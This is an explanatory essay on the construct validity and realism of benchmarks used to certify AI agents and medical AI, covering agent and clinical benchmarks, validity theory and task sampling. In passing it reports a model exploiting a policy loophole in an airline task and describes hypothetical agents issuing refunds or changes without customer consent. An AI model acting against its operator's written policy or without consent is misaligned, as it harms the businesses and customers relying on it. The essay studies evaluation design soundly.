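# Construct validity and realism of benchmarks used to certify AI agents and medical AI

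## Benchmarks, certification and what makes a test valid

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a procedure for running an AI system on them and scoring the result. Researchers built most of the well-known benchmarks to compare models and track progress from year to year. Caban (2026), in *Measurement Without Validity*, observes that deployment decisions, safety certifications and claims of regulatory compliance for AI agents are now also based on benchmark scores. An AI agent is a system that takes a series of actions with tools, such as browsing, running code or changing records, to reach a goal. Clinical AI, meaning systems that inform or make decisions about patients' care, raises the same issue.

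Whether a benchmark score can justify certification depends on the benchmark's *construct validity*, a term that psychologists coined in the 1950s for tests of people. A construct is an ability or property that the makers of a test want to measure but cannot observe directly, such as safe triage. Construct validity is the degree to which evidence supports reading a score as a measure of the construct. A large, popular and difficult benchmark can still have very low construct validity.

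### The parts of a benchmark

Testing a model that answers questions takes only a prompt, a response and a grading rule, but testing an agent takes more. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, an engineering guide from the AI company Anthropic, names most of the parts. A *task* is one test with defined inputs and success criteria, and each attempt at it is a *trial*. The agent works inside an *environment*, such as a copy of a booking system, and changes it as it goes. The *transcript* records everything the agent wrote and did, while the *outcome* is the state of the environment at the end. A flight-booking agent may tell the customer that the booking went through, but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database. A *grader*, which can be a program, a human expert or another AI model, scores the transcript, the outcome or both. Evaluators then average the results into an aggregate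 score, typically the percentage of tasks passed.

Averaging discards information about how an agent failed. An agent that passes 40 of 50 tasks scores 80% whether it refused to do the other ten or sent ten payments to the wrong people.

Testing an agent differs from testing single answers mainly because its steps depend on each other. Suppose a job takes 20 steps and the agent gets each one right 98% of the time, independently, and can't recover from a mistake. It completes the whole job correctly about 67% of the time (0.98^20), although a test of isolated steps would give a score of 98%. Real agents notice and repair some of their mistakes, so this is only a rough picture. The score also depends on the harness, the software that feeds the model its inputs and carries out its actions. As Anthropic points out, anyone who tests "an agent" is testing the model and harness together. The international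 network of AI institutes NAAIMES (2026) leaves agent evaluations out of its best-practice document partly for such reasons. It lists the agent's reliability, the design of the harness and the configuration of the sandbox as extra things to get right.

### How the main agent benchmarks came about

SWE-bench was a response to coding tests that a model could solve in a few lines. For *SWE-bench* (2023), Jimenez, Yang and colleagues collected about 90,000 pull requests, which are proposed code changes, from 12 popular Python projects on the code-hosting site GitHub. They selected the accepted ones that resolved a reported issue and also changed the project's tests. Then they ran those tests before and after the human fix, and kept a task only if at least one test went from failing to passing. That left 2,294 tasks, about one pull request in forty. The model receives the issue and the codebase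 and must produce a patch that passes the tests, including a median of 51 that check whether older functions still work. The best model of 2023, Claude 2, solved 1.96% of the tasks. It solved 4.8% of the same tasks when given the files that the human fix had edited. According to *Repository Structure-Aware Training Makes SLMs Better Issue Resolver* (2024), OpenAI later worked with the SWE-bench team on a cleaned version, SWE-bench Verified, because some tasks had overly specific tests or vague descriptions. Anthropic reports that scores on the cleaned version rose from 40% to over 80% in one year.

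Live websites change from day to day and block automated visitors, so Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *WebArena*, tested agents on their own working copies of a shopping site, a discussion forum, a code-collaboration site and a content management system, filled with data from real sites. They chose these categories after going through about 200 examples from their own browser histories. They asked annotators to write creative tasks and avoid obvious requests such as opening an account. The annotators wrote 241 templates, which expand to 812 tasks. These tasks are interesting, but probably not a fair sample of what people do online. Programs check most results by looking at the state of the site, for example whether an order exists. The best GPT-4 agent of the time completed 14.41% of the tasks and people completed 78.24%. *WebATLAS* (2025) takes the human figure as a sign that many tasks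 cannot be done at all, though some of the human failures may have been ordinary mistakes, and uses a quality-controlled subset of 165 tasks.

Neither benchmark includes a customer. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), developed at the company Sierra, adds one. A language model plays a user who reveals information bit by bit, while the agent has to follow a written company policy. The benchmark has 115 retail tasks and 50 airline tasks, and the airline tasks use a database of 300 flights and 2,000 reservations. The researchers designed the databases and policies by hand, used GPT-4 to help generate the entries, and then rewrote each user's instructions over repeated trial runs until only one final database state could be right. The grader compares the agent's final database with that state and checks that the agent's messages contain any required facts. GPT-4o, a leading model in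 2024, passed about 61% of the retail tasks and 35% of the airline tasks. The researchers chose these two industries partly because their data are easy to invent and common sense is enough to draft their rules.

### From exam questions to simulated records

Early medical benchmarks used existing material. In *What Disease does this Patient Have?*, Jin, Pan and colleagues (2020) assembled MedQA from professional board examinations, with 12,723 questions in English, 34,251 in simplified Chinese and 14,123 in traditional Chinese. The English questions come from the United States Medical Licensing Examination and each offers four options, according to *Medmarks* (2026). Such questions are easy to grade and already have a human standard for comparison. The best method in 2020 answered 36.7% of the English questions correctly.

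Later benchmarks came closer to clinical work, which made them harder to grade. *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025) describes HealthBench, a set of 5,000 health conversations developed with 262 physicians across 60 countries. Physicians wrote the rubrics, the lists of criteria for scoring an open answer. The survey reports that leading models doubled their average scores within a year, but worst-case performance was a third lower and behaviour in emergencies remained unreliable. In *A primer on evaluation methods for large language models in healthcare*, McKinney, Vu and colleagues (2026) follow this progression to MedHELM, which covers 121 clinical tasks, and to agent benchmarks such as MedAgentBench and PhysicianBench, where the system has to navigate a health-record environment. They regard exam questions as an early signal that captures recall more than usefulness in practice.

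### Two invented systems

Two imaginary products make it easier to see what a certificate would need from tests like these.

The first is an airline refund agent. It chats with passengers, looks up their bookings, applies the airline's written policy and can issue refunds without human approval. It can make payments that the policy forbids, withhold money that the airline owes, or make the correct change to a booking without the passenger's consent. An insurer wants proof that such mistakes are rare before it covers the resulting losses.

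The other product is a symptom triage assistant. A member of the public describes their symptoms, and the assistant asks follow-up questions, then recommends emergency care, a same-day appointment, a routine appointment or care at home. *Under-triage* is advice that is less urgent than the case requires, and it can be fatal. *Over-triage* is advice that is more urgent than the case requires, and it crowds emergency departments with people who don't need to be there. A regulator has to decide whether the public may use the assistant without a clinician supervising.

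### Ranking systems and certifying one

Certification is a formal decision by a regulator, licensing body, auditor or insurer that a system meets a stated standard for a stated use. This decision requires an accurate measure of how well the system performs in that use, whereas a ranking only has to put systems in the right order.

Suppose that three versions of the refund agent sit a benchmark and then work for a month with real passengers, and that the insurer requires 75% of cases handled correctly. (All figures are invented.)

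| Version | Benchmark score | Correct at work |
|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 70% |
| B | 80% | 60% |
| C | 70% | 50% |

The benchmark ranks the agents perfectly, so whoever buys the top scorer gets the best agent, but it is useless as a basis for certification because two versions clear the 75% mark on the test and none clears it at work. McKinney and colleagues distinguish correlation from agreement. *Correlation* measures whether two sets of values rise and fall together, and in the table it is exactly 1. *Agreement* measures whether the values coincide. One measure of agreement, the concordance correlation coefficient, is twice the covariance divided by the sum of the two variances and the squared difference between the means. Here that is 2 × 66.7 / (66.7 + 66.7 + 20²), or 0.25. Caban likewise wants absolute agreement between an agent's success rates with simulated users and with real ones,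 and does not accept a matching order instead.

Faults that affect every system equally also do little harm to rankings. If one task in ten is impossible, all scores fall but the order stays mostly the same. An insurer that requires a score of 95%, though, would reject even a flawless agent, because no agent can score above 90%.

The named use determines which number has to be right. If 5% of the triage assistant's users have an emergency, an assistant that never recommends emergency care is correct about whether there is an emergency for 95% of users, but the regulator needs to know how it performs for the other 5%. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, from the US standards agency NIST, introduced draft guidance in January 2026. It says that such evaluations cannot meet every objective and recommends them especially where time, expertise or money is short.

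### Construct validity

The term *construct validity* comes from a committee of the American Psychological Association that worked from 1950 to 1954 on what researchers should investigate before they publish a test. Cronbach and Meehl (1955) developed the idea in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, which distinguishes it from other ways of validating a test. To establish *content validity*, the tester defines the whole universe of relevant tasks and samples from it systematically. To establish *criterion validity*, the tester compares scores with an independent measure of success, taken either at the same time (concurrent) or later (predictive). Construct validation is needed when neither the universe of tasks nor any single criterion adequately defines the quality being tested.

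In their hypothetical example, scores on a test correlate 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear that they failed an exam. The scores can be used to predict sweating without interpreting what the test measures. But if someone claims that it measures proneness to anxiety, the investigator needs more evidence, because it might measure academic ambition instead. The scores also correlate 0.45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of tenseness and 0.68 with an existing anxiety scale, but hardly at all with social class or vocational aims. These results make the ambition interpretation look unlikely and are consistent with the anxiety interpretation, which they could have contradicted.

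A high SWE-bench score might reflect skill at repairing software or memory of public code. Jimenez and colleagues tested for memorization by comparing results on issues from before and after the start of 2023. Claude 2, given the right files, solved 4.87% of the older issues and 4.23% of the newer ones. Most other models also showed little difference, with GPT-4 as the exception. This is the right kind of check, though such low scores make it a weak one.

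Cronbach and Meehl wrote that "one does not validate a test, but only a principle for making inferences." A SWE-bench score could support the inference that one model fixes well-tested Python bugs more often than another, without supporting the inference that a company can let the higher-scoring model maintain a payment system. Cronbach and Meehl put the burden of proof on the test, and held that nobody is justified in basing final decisions on it until there is supporting evidence.

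The psychologist Samuel Messick went further and combined the separate kinds of validity into one. In *Validity*, Messick (1987) argued that construct validity is the only type, and that it requires several lines of evidence about both what a score means and what follows from using it. His 1989 chapter in the handbook *Educational Measurement*, which Shepard judged a landmark in *Evaluating Test Validity*, made this the standard view. In *Validity of Psychological Assessment*, Messick (1994) called the old division "fragmented and incomplete", partly because it left out the social consequences of using scores. On this view, the refund agent's certifier must still compare scores with real refunds even if the test covers refund requests well, because content and criterion evidence support different parts of one case. Michael Kane later recast that case as a chain of inferences called a validity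 argument.

Test theory describes two main ways the case for a test's validity can fail. One is *construct underrepresentation*, in which the test leaves out part of the construct. Sun, Gibbons and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Benchmarks*, imagine a medical practice hiring a junior doctor, "Dr. A.I.", because of excellent licensing-exam results. The United Kingdom requires human graduates to pass both a multiple-choice knowledge test and an assessment of clinical and professional skills. The paper also cites a study in which GPT-4 passed Japan's medical licensing exams, but language models sometimes chose answers that a doctor must never choose. SWE-bench also has gaps, because its filters remove every issue for which nobody changed a test.

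Test scores can also vary for reasons unrelated to the ability being tested, which is called *construct-irrelevant variance*. Anthropic describes an example that an audit found in the coding benchmark Terminal-Bench. If a task asks for a script without naming a file path, but the tests look for it at one particular path, a capable agent can fail by saving a good script elsewhere, so the score depends partly on luck in guessing the path.

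### Realism and validity

Realism is the degree to which a test's inputs, tools, users and consequences match those met in use. A test can be realistic without being valid, or valid without being realistic. The history above encourages people to treat the two as the same, because tests moved from exam questions to conversations and then to whole record systems.

In a τ-bench task where a customer wants to return an item, the customer's messages are natural, the tools resemble a shop's and the policy requires the customer's explicit confirmation before any return. An agent that issues the return without confirmation still leaves the database in the correct state, so the grader passes it. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that a pass may be "necessary but not sufficient" for success. For the invented refund agent, acting without consent is one of the errors the insurer worries about, and more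 realistic dialogue would not enable this grader to detect it. Caban cites an audit in which agents that did nothing passed 38% of airline booking tasks. A grader that compares only final databases will pass such agents whenever the correct outcome is no change.

A grader can also fail an agent that did well. Anthropic reports that its model Opus 4.5 "failed" a flight-booking task in τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench, by finding a loophole in the policy that led to a better solution for the user. Whether the grader was wrong depends on the construct the benchmark is meant to measure. If that is service to passengers, the grader was wrong, but an airline that wants its policy applied as intended might agree with the failing grade.

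A tester could give the triage assistant two typed descriptions of the same patient with a headache. They are identical except that in one the pain built up over a day, and in the other it reached full force within seconds, a warning sign of bleeding around the brain. The task is artificial, because no member of the public would write such a pair. But if the assistant gives both the same routine advice, the tester learns from two short prompts that it ignored the one fact that should have changed its answer.

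Cronbach and Meehl did not object to artificial tests. They noted that the score on a block test may predict something an employer cares about, even though the employer doesn't care whether a worker can manipulate blocks. A column of mercury doesn't look like a measure of heat either, but people accepted it as one because its readings tracked what they felt, different observers got the same result, and it made other measurements more regular. The headache pairs would similarly need evidence that assistants which fail them also under-triage real patients.

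## Stating the claim and choosing tasks that represent the work

Before anyone can judge whether a benchmark supports a certificate, the certifier has to write down the exact claim. "The triage assistant is safe" won't do, because no test result could contradict it. A usable claim names the system, its users, the setting, how much the system does on its own and how much harm is acceptable. For the triage assistant, with invented figures, it might be this:

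> When adults in England type their own symptoms in English into version 3.1 of the assistant, and no clinician checks the advice, it recommends something less urgent to at most 2 in 100 users who need emergency care, and recommends emergency care to at most 10 in 100 users who don't need it.

Each part of the claim affects which evidence counts. To use results from version 3.0, the maker must argue that nothing relevant has changed since. A claim about adults doesn't cover a parent asking about a feverish baby, so the maker must either turn such users away or widen the claim and test the assistant on children. The country matters because the right advice depends on which services are open and on local rules, such as the Australian ones in the benchmark AusClinBench. If a nurse reviewed every recommendation, the claim would be about the nurse and the assistant together, and the nurse might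 catch the assistant's mistakes or come to trust it too much.

The refund agent's insurer would state acceptable harm in money, for example that wrong decisions cost at most $5,000 per 1,000 conversations. The share of tasks passed is the wrong statistic for testing that claim, because one mistaken payment of $3,000 costs as much as sixty of $50.

Benchmarks also rest on assumptions about users and settings, which their makers often leave unstated. Raman, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2026), in *Healthcare LLM Benchmarks Are Only as Good as Their Explicit Assumptions*, propose that designers publish a short form called a BenchmarkCard. Designers record on it who wrote the examples, whether each example contains all the information needed, whether it is a single message or a conversation, whether the model's answer counts as the final decision, and what outcome the score measures. Anyone planning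 to deploy a system then notes which of these conditions hold in their own setting. In the paper's worked example, physicians wrote complete, single-message cases, and the planned product is an assistant for patients. Four of the five conditions do not hold for that product, and the other, complete information, holds only partially.

Raman and colleagues separate *task assumptions*, which a tester can check by comparing test conversations with real ones, from *outcome assumptions*, which also require data on what people did afterwards. They apply this distinction to a randomized trial in which people consulted language models about medical cases. The models identified the condition in 95% of cases when they received complete prompts. Accuracy fell to 83% with single messages written by patients, 64% with back-and-forth conversations, and 34% in the trial itself. Raman and colleagues attribute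 the first 31 points of the drop to task assumptions and the remaining 30 to outcome assumptions. They obtained the 30 by subtraction, so it also includes any unmeasured difference between test and trial, and they warn that the figures may not carry over to other settings. If the split is roughly right, rewriting the test questions would have closed only about half of the gap.

### Kane's validity argument

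The educational measurement researcher Michael Kane developed a way to organize the evidence that links a test score to a decision. In the version set out in *Validating the Interpretations and Uses of Test Scores* (Kane, 2013), the tester first writes down every inference that the intended use of the score depends on, then looks for evidence for and against each one. *Validation of educational assessments*, a primer for medical educators, describes four inferences that lead from a single performance to a decision. Suppose the triage assistant gives the right advice in 460 of 500 test cases, or 92%.

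1. *Scoring* goes from what the assistant wrote to a mark. If it tells someone with a tight chest to "see a doctor today, or go to hospital if it gets worse", the grader has to decide whether that counts as a same-day appointment or as emergency care. The tester needs evidence that clinicians who mark the same replies separately reach the same verdict, and that the answer key is right.
2. *Generalization* goes from these 500 cases to all the cases that could have been in the test. If 300 of the 500 are about chest pain, the 92% is mostly a fact about chest pain. *It does not have to be either or!*, on assessing medical competence, stresses that this step needs many measurements, from items that represent the test domain well.
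3. *Extrapolation* goes from the test to real life. Real users forget to mention things, stop replying halfway through or misread the advice. The tester has to compare test results with what happens when such people use the assistant.
4. *Decision* goes from performance in real life to permission. Even if the assistant really is right 92% of the time in use, the regulator must still ask how much of the other 8% is under-triage, and what users would have done without the assistant.

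Strong evidence for one step can't make up for missing evidence at another. If the grading is perfect but the cases came from a textbook, the regulator still doesn't know how well the assistant handles real cases.

These four inferences start from tasks that already exist. According to *Where Assessment Validation and Responsible AI Meet* (2024), researchers who applied Kane's framework to the TOEFL, an English-language test, in 2008 added three more. One of these, *domain definition*, links the tasks on the test to the work or study that the claim is about. Domain definition is the part of the argument that depends on content validity, and most of the rest of this section explains how to supply it.

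A validity argument can support some uses of a score without supporting certification, as an example from human assessment shows. *Preliminary validity evidence for a platform-specific assessment tool for robotic setup* reports on a checklist for people who prepare surgical robots for an operation. Yes-or-no items with written definitions support the scoring step, and agreement between independent raters supports generalization. Evidence for extrapolation is partial. Candidates worked on a real robot, but their scores agreed only modestly with an established measure of robotic skill. The study concludes that the evidence justifies using the checklist for feedback in training but not yet for accreditation. A benchmark developer could likewise report that a score is good enough for choosing between two versions of the refund agent but not for insuring either.

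Evidence that supports one use of a test doesn't automatically support another. *Advancing the assessment of clinical reasoning across the health professions* gives the example of an exam that shows whether medical students have learned enough to pass a pediatrics placement. The same evidence wouldn't justify using the exam to license pediatric residents for independent practice. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025), which applies Kane's approach to machine learning, adds that more general claims need stronger conditions and more extensive evidence. A developer who can't gather more evidence can often narrow the claim instead.

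### How benchmark builders handle these steps

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), the largest survey of current practice, suggests that many builders make little progress on the early steps. It started from 46,114 papers at six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. A keyword search reduced these to 2,189, and a language model discarded the clearly unsuitable ones, leaving 522. Then 29 experts reviewed those by hand and kept 445 that introduced a new or substantially changed benchmark. A reviewer answered 21 questions about each one, covering what the benchmark was meant to measure, the tasks, the scoring and the claims. Two reviewers independently coded a sample of 46 papers, and their chance-corrected agreement was only moderate (0.52, where 1 is perfect), so differences of a few percentage points in the results don't mean much.

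About 22% of the papers never defined what they measured. Of those that did, 48% used a contested definition, for instance of "harmlessness". This implies that only about 41% of the benchmarks had a definition that most researchers would accept. In 61% of cases, the benchmark measured a composite of several abilities. A triage score is also a composite, since an assistant can fail by not asking about the crucial symptom or by misjudging the answer, and a single total doesn't show which happened.

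Benchmark makers often built tasks from whatever data was easy to get. About 12% of benchmarks relied entirely on this method, called convenience sampling, and another 27% used it in part. Only 17% included any tasks drawn at random from a defined set. Bean and colleagues illustrate the danger with AIME, a mathematics competition that bans calculators. Its problems use numbers that are easy to work with by hand, so a benchmark made from them can't predict how well a model handles larger numbers. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, and just 16% reported uncertainty estimates or statistical tests when comparing models. For about half (53%), the makers offered some evidence that the benchmark measured what they said it did.

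The paper makes eight recommendations:

- define the phenomenon and state what falls outside it;
- keep unrelated skills, such as following a rigid output format, from affecting the score;
- sample tasks so that they represent the whole task space;
- disclose the weaknesses of any reused dataset;
- check whether test questions have leaked into training data, and hold some back;
- report sample sizes and uncertainty;
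- analyze the errors that models make;
- justify each choice that links the phenomenon to the final score.

Bean and colleagues assess GSM8K, a popular set of school arithmetic problems, as an example. They find it generally valid as a test of grade-school mathematics, but want more clarity where people read the score as evidence of logical reasoning in general, a wider claim that the same tasks don't support.

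The review's design excludes benchmarks that companies release without peer review and those published in specialist venues, which include much of the medical literature. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Leaderboard*, partly address this omission with MedCheck, a checklist of 46 criteria for medical benchmarks in five stages, from design to governance. They applied it to 56 benchmarks and found that the tests differed widely from clinical practice, had little protection against leaked questions, and generally did not assess whether models stay reliable when inputs vary or can detect their own uncertainty.

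### Listing, weighting and drawing the tasks

To sample tasks properly, the tester needs a list of the tasks the work involves. An airline can compile one for the refund agent by sorting a year of customer contacts into types. For a claim about work in general, the nearest equivalent is O\*NET, a US Department of Labor database that describes the tasks in each occupation and rates their relevance, importance and frequency.

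*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), from OpenAI, probably makes the most systematic use of such a list of any AI benchmark. It covers the nine sectors that each contribute over 5% of US gross domestic product. From these it selects the mainly digital occupations with the largest total wages, 44 in all. An occupation counts as mainly digital if at least 60% of its tasks, weighted by the O\*NET ratings, can be done on a computer. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote 30 tasks for each occupation from their own work, 1,320 in total, and matched them to the O\*NET list to make sure they covered it broadly. Each task went through at least three human reviews, and the tasks take an expert seven hours on average. Other experts graded a subset of 220 tasks by comparing unlabelled pieces of work. In 2025, they rated the best model's work as good as or better than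 the professional's in 47.6% of comparisons.

GDPval covers its list well, but it doesn't sample work in proportion to how much of it people do. Every occupation has the same number of tasks, however many people do the job, and the experts chose which pieces of their work to submit. The average score therefore weights occupations equally, rather than by hours worked or money earned. Patwardhan and colleagues also left out tasks that require communication between people, proprietary software or personal information, and they supply the full context in each prompt. A refund agent spends nearly all its time talking to customers, looking up their personal data and working out what they want, so a high GDPval score would be a weak reason to insure it.

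Once the list exists, the tester has to decide how many cases of each type to draw. Drawing in proportion to frequency is simple, but it wastes most of the test on routine cases. One alternative is to multiply each type's frequency by the harm that an error causes. Suppose that the refund agent deals with three types of request. (All figures are invented.)

| Type of request | Share of contacts | Average loss per error | Test cases | Errors found |
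|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancelled flight | 70% | $50 | 140 | 7 |
| Missed connection | 25% | $200 | 200 | 10 |
| Group booking | 5% | $3,000 | 600 | 12 |

Multiplying frequency by loss gives 35, 50 and 150, so the tester splits the 940 test cases in that ratio. Drawing cases in proportion to frequency alone would have included only 47 group bookings. At the 2% error rate found here, the tester would expect about one error among them, which is too few to estimate the error rate reliably.

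The raw result is 29 errors in 940 cases, a pass rate of 96.9%. This rate reflects the mix of cases in the test, so the tester has to reweight the results to match the real mix. Out of 1,000 real conversations, 700 concern cancelled flights, and a 5% error rate makes 35 errors costing $1,750. The same calculation gives 12.5 errors costing $2,500 for missed connections and one error costing $3,000 for group bookings. The total is $7,250 per 1,000 conversations, which exceeds the insurer's limit of $5,000. Group bookings account for 2% of the errors and 41% of the loss.

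Harm weights are harder to agree on in medicine because there is no accepted way to weigh a missed stroke against an unnecessary trip to hospital. This is one reason the claim for the triage assistant contains two separate limits. The tester can still sample a much higher share of emergencies than the 5% that occur among users, provided they keep the results for emergencies separate from those for everyone else.

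Within each type, the tester should draw cases from the log at random. If staff pick them, they will tend to pick the ones they remember, which are likely to be unusual. Some dangerous cases, such as a new kind of fraud, may not be in the log. Experts can write those, and the tester can report them separately because their frequency is unknown.

### Four sources of tasks

Tasks can come from sources other than logs. *Work Agents* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agents that carry out digital work, distinguishes four ways to construct tasks.

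| Source | Examples | Main advantage | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts write the tasks | GAIA (finding and combining information), LegalBench (legal judgment) | Difficulty and requirements are easy to control | Some conditions of real work are missing |
| Real requests | SWE-bench, SpreadsheetBench (workbook problems from user forums) | The materials are authentic | Coverage depends on the data source and the filters |
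| Software environments | WebArena, OSWorld (desktop programs) | The grader can inspect what the agent actually changed | Only states that someone can build and check are covered |
| Professional workspaces | GDPval, TheAgentCompany (simulated company services) | Closest to a whole assignment | Construction and checking usually cost more |

Xu and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between control and realism, with expert-written tasks at one end and workspaces at the other. The Remote Labor Index, made from real freelance projects, is also near the realistic end. The categories overlap, and a certifier would normally combine them. For the refund agent, logged requests provide the right mix of tasks, a copy of the booking system lets the certifier check the result, and experts add frauds that nobody has tried yet.

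The triage assistant is a harder case. A real message from the public has no known correct answer, because usually no clinician examined the person at the time. Someone has to find out what happened to the person afterwards, or a panel has to decide from the text alone what the right advice was. When an expert invents a case, the answer is clear because the expert also chose the diagnosis, but the description tends to contain exactly the facts that lead to it.

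Real requests also reflect who sent them and which product they were sent to. For *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries*, Feng, Patel and colleagues (2026) built a question bank, Real-POCQi, from questions that US physicians asked OpenEvidence, an AI tool for clinicians, during one week in June 2026. They excluded questions that might identify a patient, follow-up questions, non-English questions, and requests for translation, documentation or summaries. They then drew 100 of the remaining questions in each of 36 specialties, half with details about a patient and half without, and used a language model to reword them lightly for privacy. The published bank consists of the 620 questions, from 30 specialties, that at least one physician later rated.

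The raters compared pairs of anonymous answers from OpenEvidence and three leading general-purpose models of the time. OpenEvidence came out ahead on all five criteria. For accuracy, the share of comparisons it won exceeded the share it lost by 25 percentage points. The other three lost more often than they won, with margins of −2 points for Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro and −21 points for GPT-5.5.

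OpenEvidence also supplied the questions, ran the survey and paid the raters. None of the authors works for the company, the statistician analyzed the data without knowing which system was which, and the questions, answers and ratings are public. These measures protect against biased analysis, but the questions still came from OpenEvidence. Physicians may send it the kinds of question it answers well, and its engineers have presumably spent years improving its answers to them. The company emailed 12,000 physicians, and only 149 (1.2%) completed the evaluation.

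Two of the study's own checks suggest that the source of the questions affected the result somewhat but did not fully explain it. OpenEvidence's lead in accuracy shrank from 25 points to 14 on questions from HealthBench. The lead was 23 points among raters without an OpenEvidence account and 34 among those with one. Feng and colleagues also discuss a study from the same month with the opposite result, in which general-purpose models beat specialized tools, including OpenEvidence, on questions from an organization's ChatGPT system. In both studies, the kind of product that had originally received the questions was rated higher. This could be a coincidence, since the studies also differed in their graders and scoring methods, but it is what one would expect if physicians choose a tool to suit the question.

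A product's own log is therefore a good source for claims about that product as people use it now, but a poor one for comparing it with competitors. The questions in Real-POCQi are real, but their proportions don't reflect use of even its own product, because the researchers gave every specialty the same quota and the final selection depended on which physicians answered the survey. It also contains only opening questions, so it can't support claims about whole conversations.

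### How existing benchmarks compare with the work

A certifier who can't afford a new test will want to know what the existing ones contain. *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (Wang, Vijayvargiya et al., 2026) matched 43 agent benchmarks, with a total of 72,342 tasks, to the 1,016 occupations in O\*NET. A language model assigned the tasks, sampled in the case of larger benchmarks, to areas of work and to skills. In a check of 90 tasks, the model and two human annotators agreed about 90% of the time.

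The tasks cluster heavily in computing and mathematics, a field that employs 7.6% of US workers. Wang and colleagues estimate that 88% of management work is done on computers, yet only 1.4% of the benchmark examples belong to that field. Legal work is 70% digital but accounts for only 0.3% of the examples. A great many tasks involve getting information or working with computers, and very few involve dealing with other people. Wang and colleagues think much of this imbalance arises because researchers favor work that is easy to describe in a prompt and easy to check.

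They also report that GDPval covers the most of the list overall, with 48% of the work areas and 59% of the skills, while SWE-bench covers 13% and 17%. But one task is enough to count an area as covered, so a benchmark with 999 programming tasks and one legal question would count as covering law. These percentages therefore show only how much of the list a benchmark misses entirely.

This mismatch is not a fault in SWE-bench if the claim is about fixing Python bugs. It matters when someone uses a high average over well-known benchmarks to argue that an agent is ready for office work generally. It also matters for the refund agent, because its insurer most needs to see its interaction with people tested. τ-bench, which simulates airline customers, is not among the 43 benchmarks.

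Rajkomar, Sudarshan and their Apple colleagues did the corresponding study for health questions, *The Validity Gap in Health AI Evaluation* (2026). They combined six public benchmarks and removed the questions that came from health professionals, leaving 18,707 from consumers. A language model labelled each one by topic, purpose, type of patient and other features. A second model gave the same labels 90% of the time on one of the datasets, and two physicians who checked 80 questions found 97% of the labels reasonable.

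They identify four gaps in the questions. Only 11% concern children or people over 65. Only 5.5% are about managing a long-term condition, the main reason for 39% of visits to doctors' offices in the United States, and 2.7% are about prevention, the main reason for 23% of visits. The share about new symptoms, 24%, is almost exactly the same as in the visits. Few questions include laboratory results (5.2%) or text copied from medical records (0.6%), although patients increasingly ask AI systems to explain such documents. Suicidal thoughts appear in just 73 questions, of which 62 come from forum posts and only nine from the newest group of benchmarks, which includes the conversational ones.

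Some of these figures depend on how the researchers combined and labelled the data. About 3,300 of the questions are prompts about sleep and fitness data, which the original developers generated by asking several questions about each of 857 case studies. Excluding these prompts raises the share for long-term conditions only to 6.7%. The age figures are less certain, because a question counts as being about an older person only if it contains a clue to age, and many people don't mention theirs.

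The comparison with office visits is the weakest part of the study, because people don't ask a chatbot the same things they see a doctor about. Rajkomar and colleagues cite an analysis of over 500,000 health conversations with Microsoft's Copilot, in which nearly one in five were about personal symptoms or managing a condition. In the six benchmarks, symptom checking and long-term conditions together make up about 30%. The categories may not match exactly, but by this comparison the benchmarks don't seem to underrepresent such questions. The study also shows only that the benchmarks contain little evidence about how models do on the rare categories, and doesn't test whether they do worse on them.

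### One set of scores, two totals

An unrepresentative mixture matters more when the system's performance is more uneven. Suppose the maker of the triage assistant extends it to answer questions about long-term conditions and prevention, and it gets 95% of questions about new symptoms right, 70% of those about long-term conditions and 80% of those about prevention. These scores are invented, but the weights in the table are the shares that Rajkomar and colleagues report for the benchmarks and for office visits, rescaled so that the three categories add up to 100%.

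| Type of question | Score | Weight in benchmarks | Weight in office visits |
|---|---|---|---|
| New symptoms | 95% | 75% | 28% |
| Long-term conditions | 70% | 17% | 45% |
| Prevention | 80% | 8% | 27% |
| **Total score** | | **89.6%** | **79.7%** |

The total is the sum of each score times its weight. With the benchmark weights it is 0.75 × 95 + 0.17 × 70 + 0.08 × 80 = 89.6, and with the visit weights it is 0.28 × 95 + 0.45 × 70 + 0.27 × 80 = 79.7. The assistant gave the same answers in both cases. If the regulator required 85%, the assistant would pass with the benchmark weights and fail with the visit weights.

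A tester can also work out in advance how much the total score could change. Going from the benchmark's mixture to that of the visits moves 47% of the weight from new symptoms to the other two categories. The best and worst scores are 25 points apart, so the total can change by at most 0.47 × 25, or about 12 points. It actually changes by about 10. If all three scores were within two points of each other, the total would change by less than one point and the weights would matter little.

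This correction needs no new tests, only scores for each category and an estimate of the real mixture. For the assistant, the right mixture is that of its own future users, not either of the two in the table. The maker could estimate it from a small trial and update the estimate after launch. If developers publish only a total score, no one else can do the calculation.

Reweighting assumes, though, that the test cases within a category resemble the real ones. If the benchmark's questions about diabetes are simple and real patients ask about three interacting drugs, a model's score of 70% overstates its performance with real patients, whatever weight the score gets. Reweighting also can't make up for having very few cases. Suppose an assistant mishandles one in four conversations with users who have suicidal thoughts. It would still have about an 8% chance of getting all nine questions on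 this topic in the newest benchmarks right, and multiplying that perfect score by the correct weight would not reveal the problem.

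## Building the test environment and the simulated users and patients

Once the tester has chosen the cases, someone has to build an environment in which the system can work on them. The refund agent needs a booking system it can change and a simulated passenger to talk to, and the triage assistant needs a simulated patient who answers its questions. Building each part involves guessing what matters in real use, and a wrong guess changes the score.

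### The parts of an agent environment

*PhysicianBench* (Liu, Mohiuddin and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the basic construction with 100 tasks drawn from real written consultations, in which a primary care doctor asks a specialist about a patient. Each task starts in its own container, an isolated copy of the software, with a server that holds that patient's record. The agent has 14 tools for searching the record, creating prescriptions, referrals, appointments and messages, and writing files. It sees only what it searches for, and it stops when it gives a final answer or reaches a step limit. Tasks take 27 tool calls on average. GPT-5.5, the best of the 12 models tested, completed 46% of the tasks on a single try.

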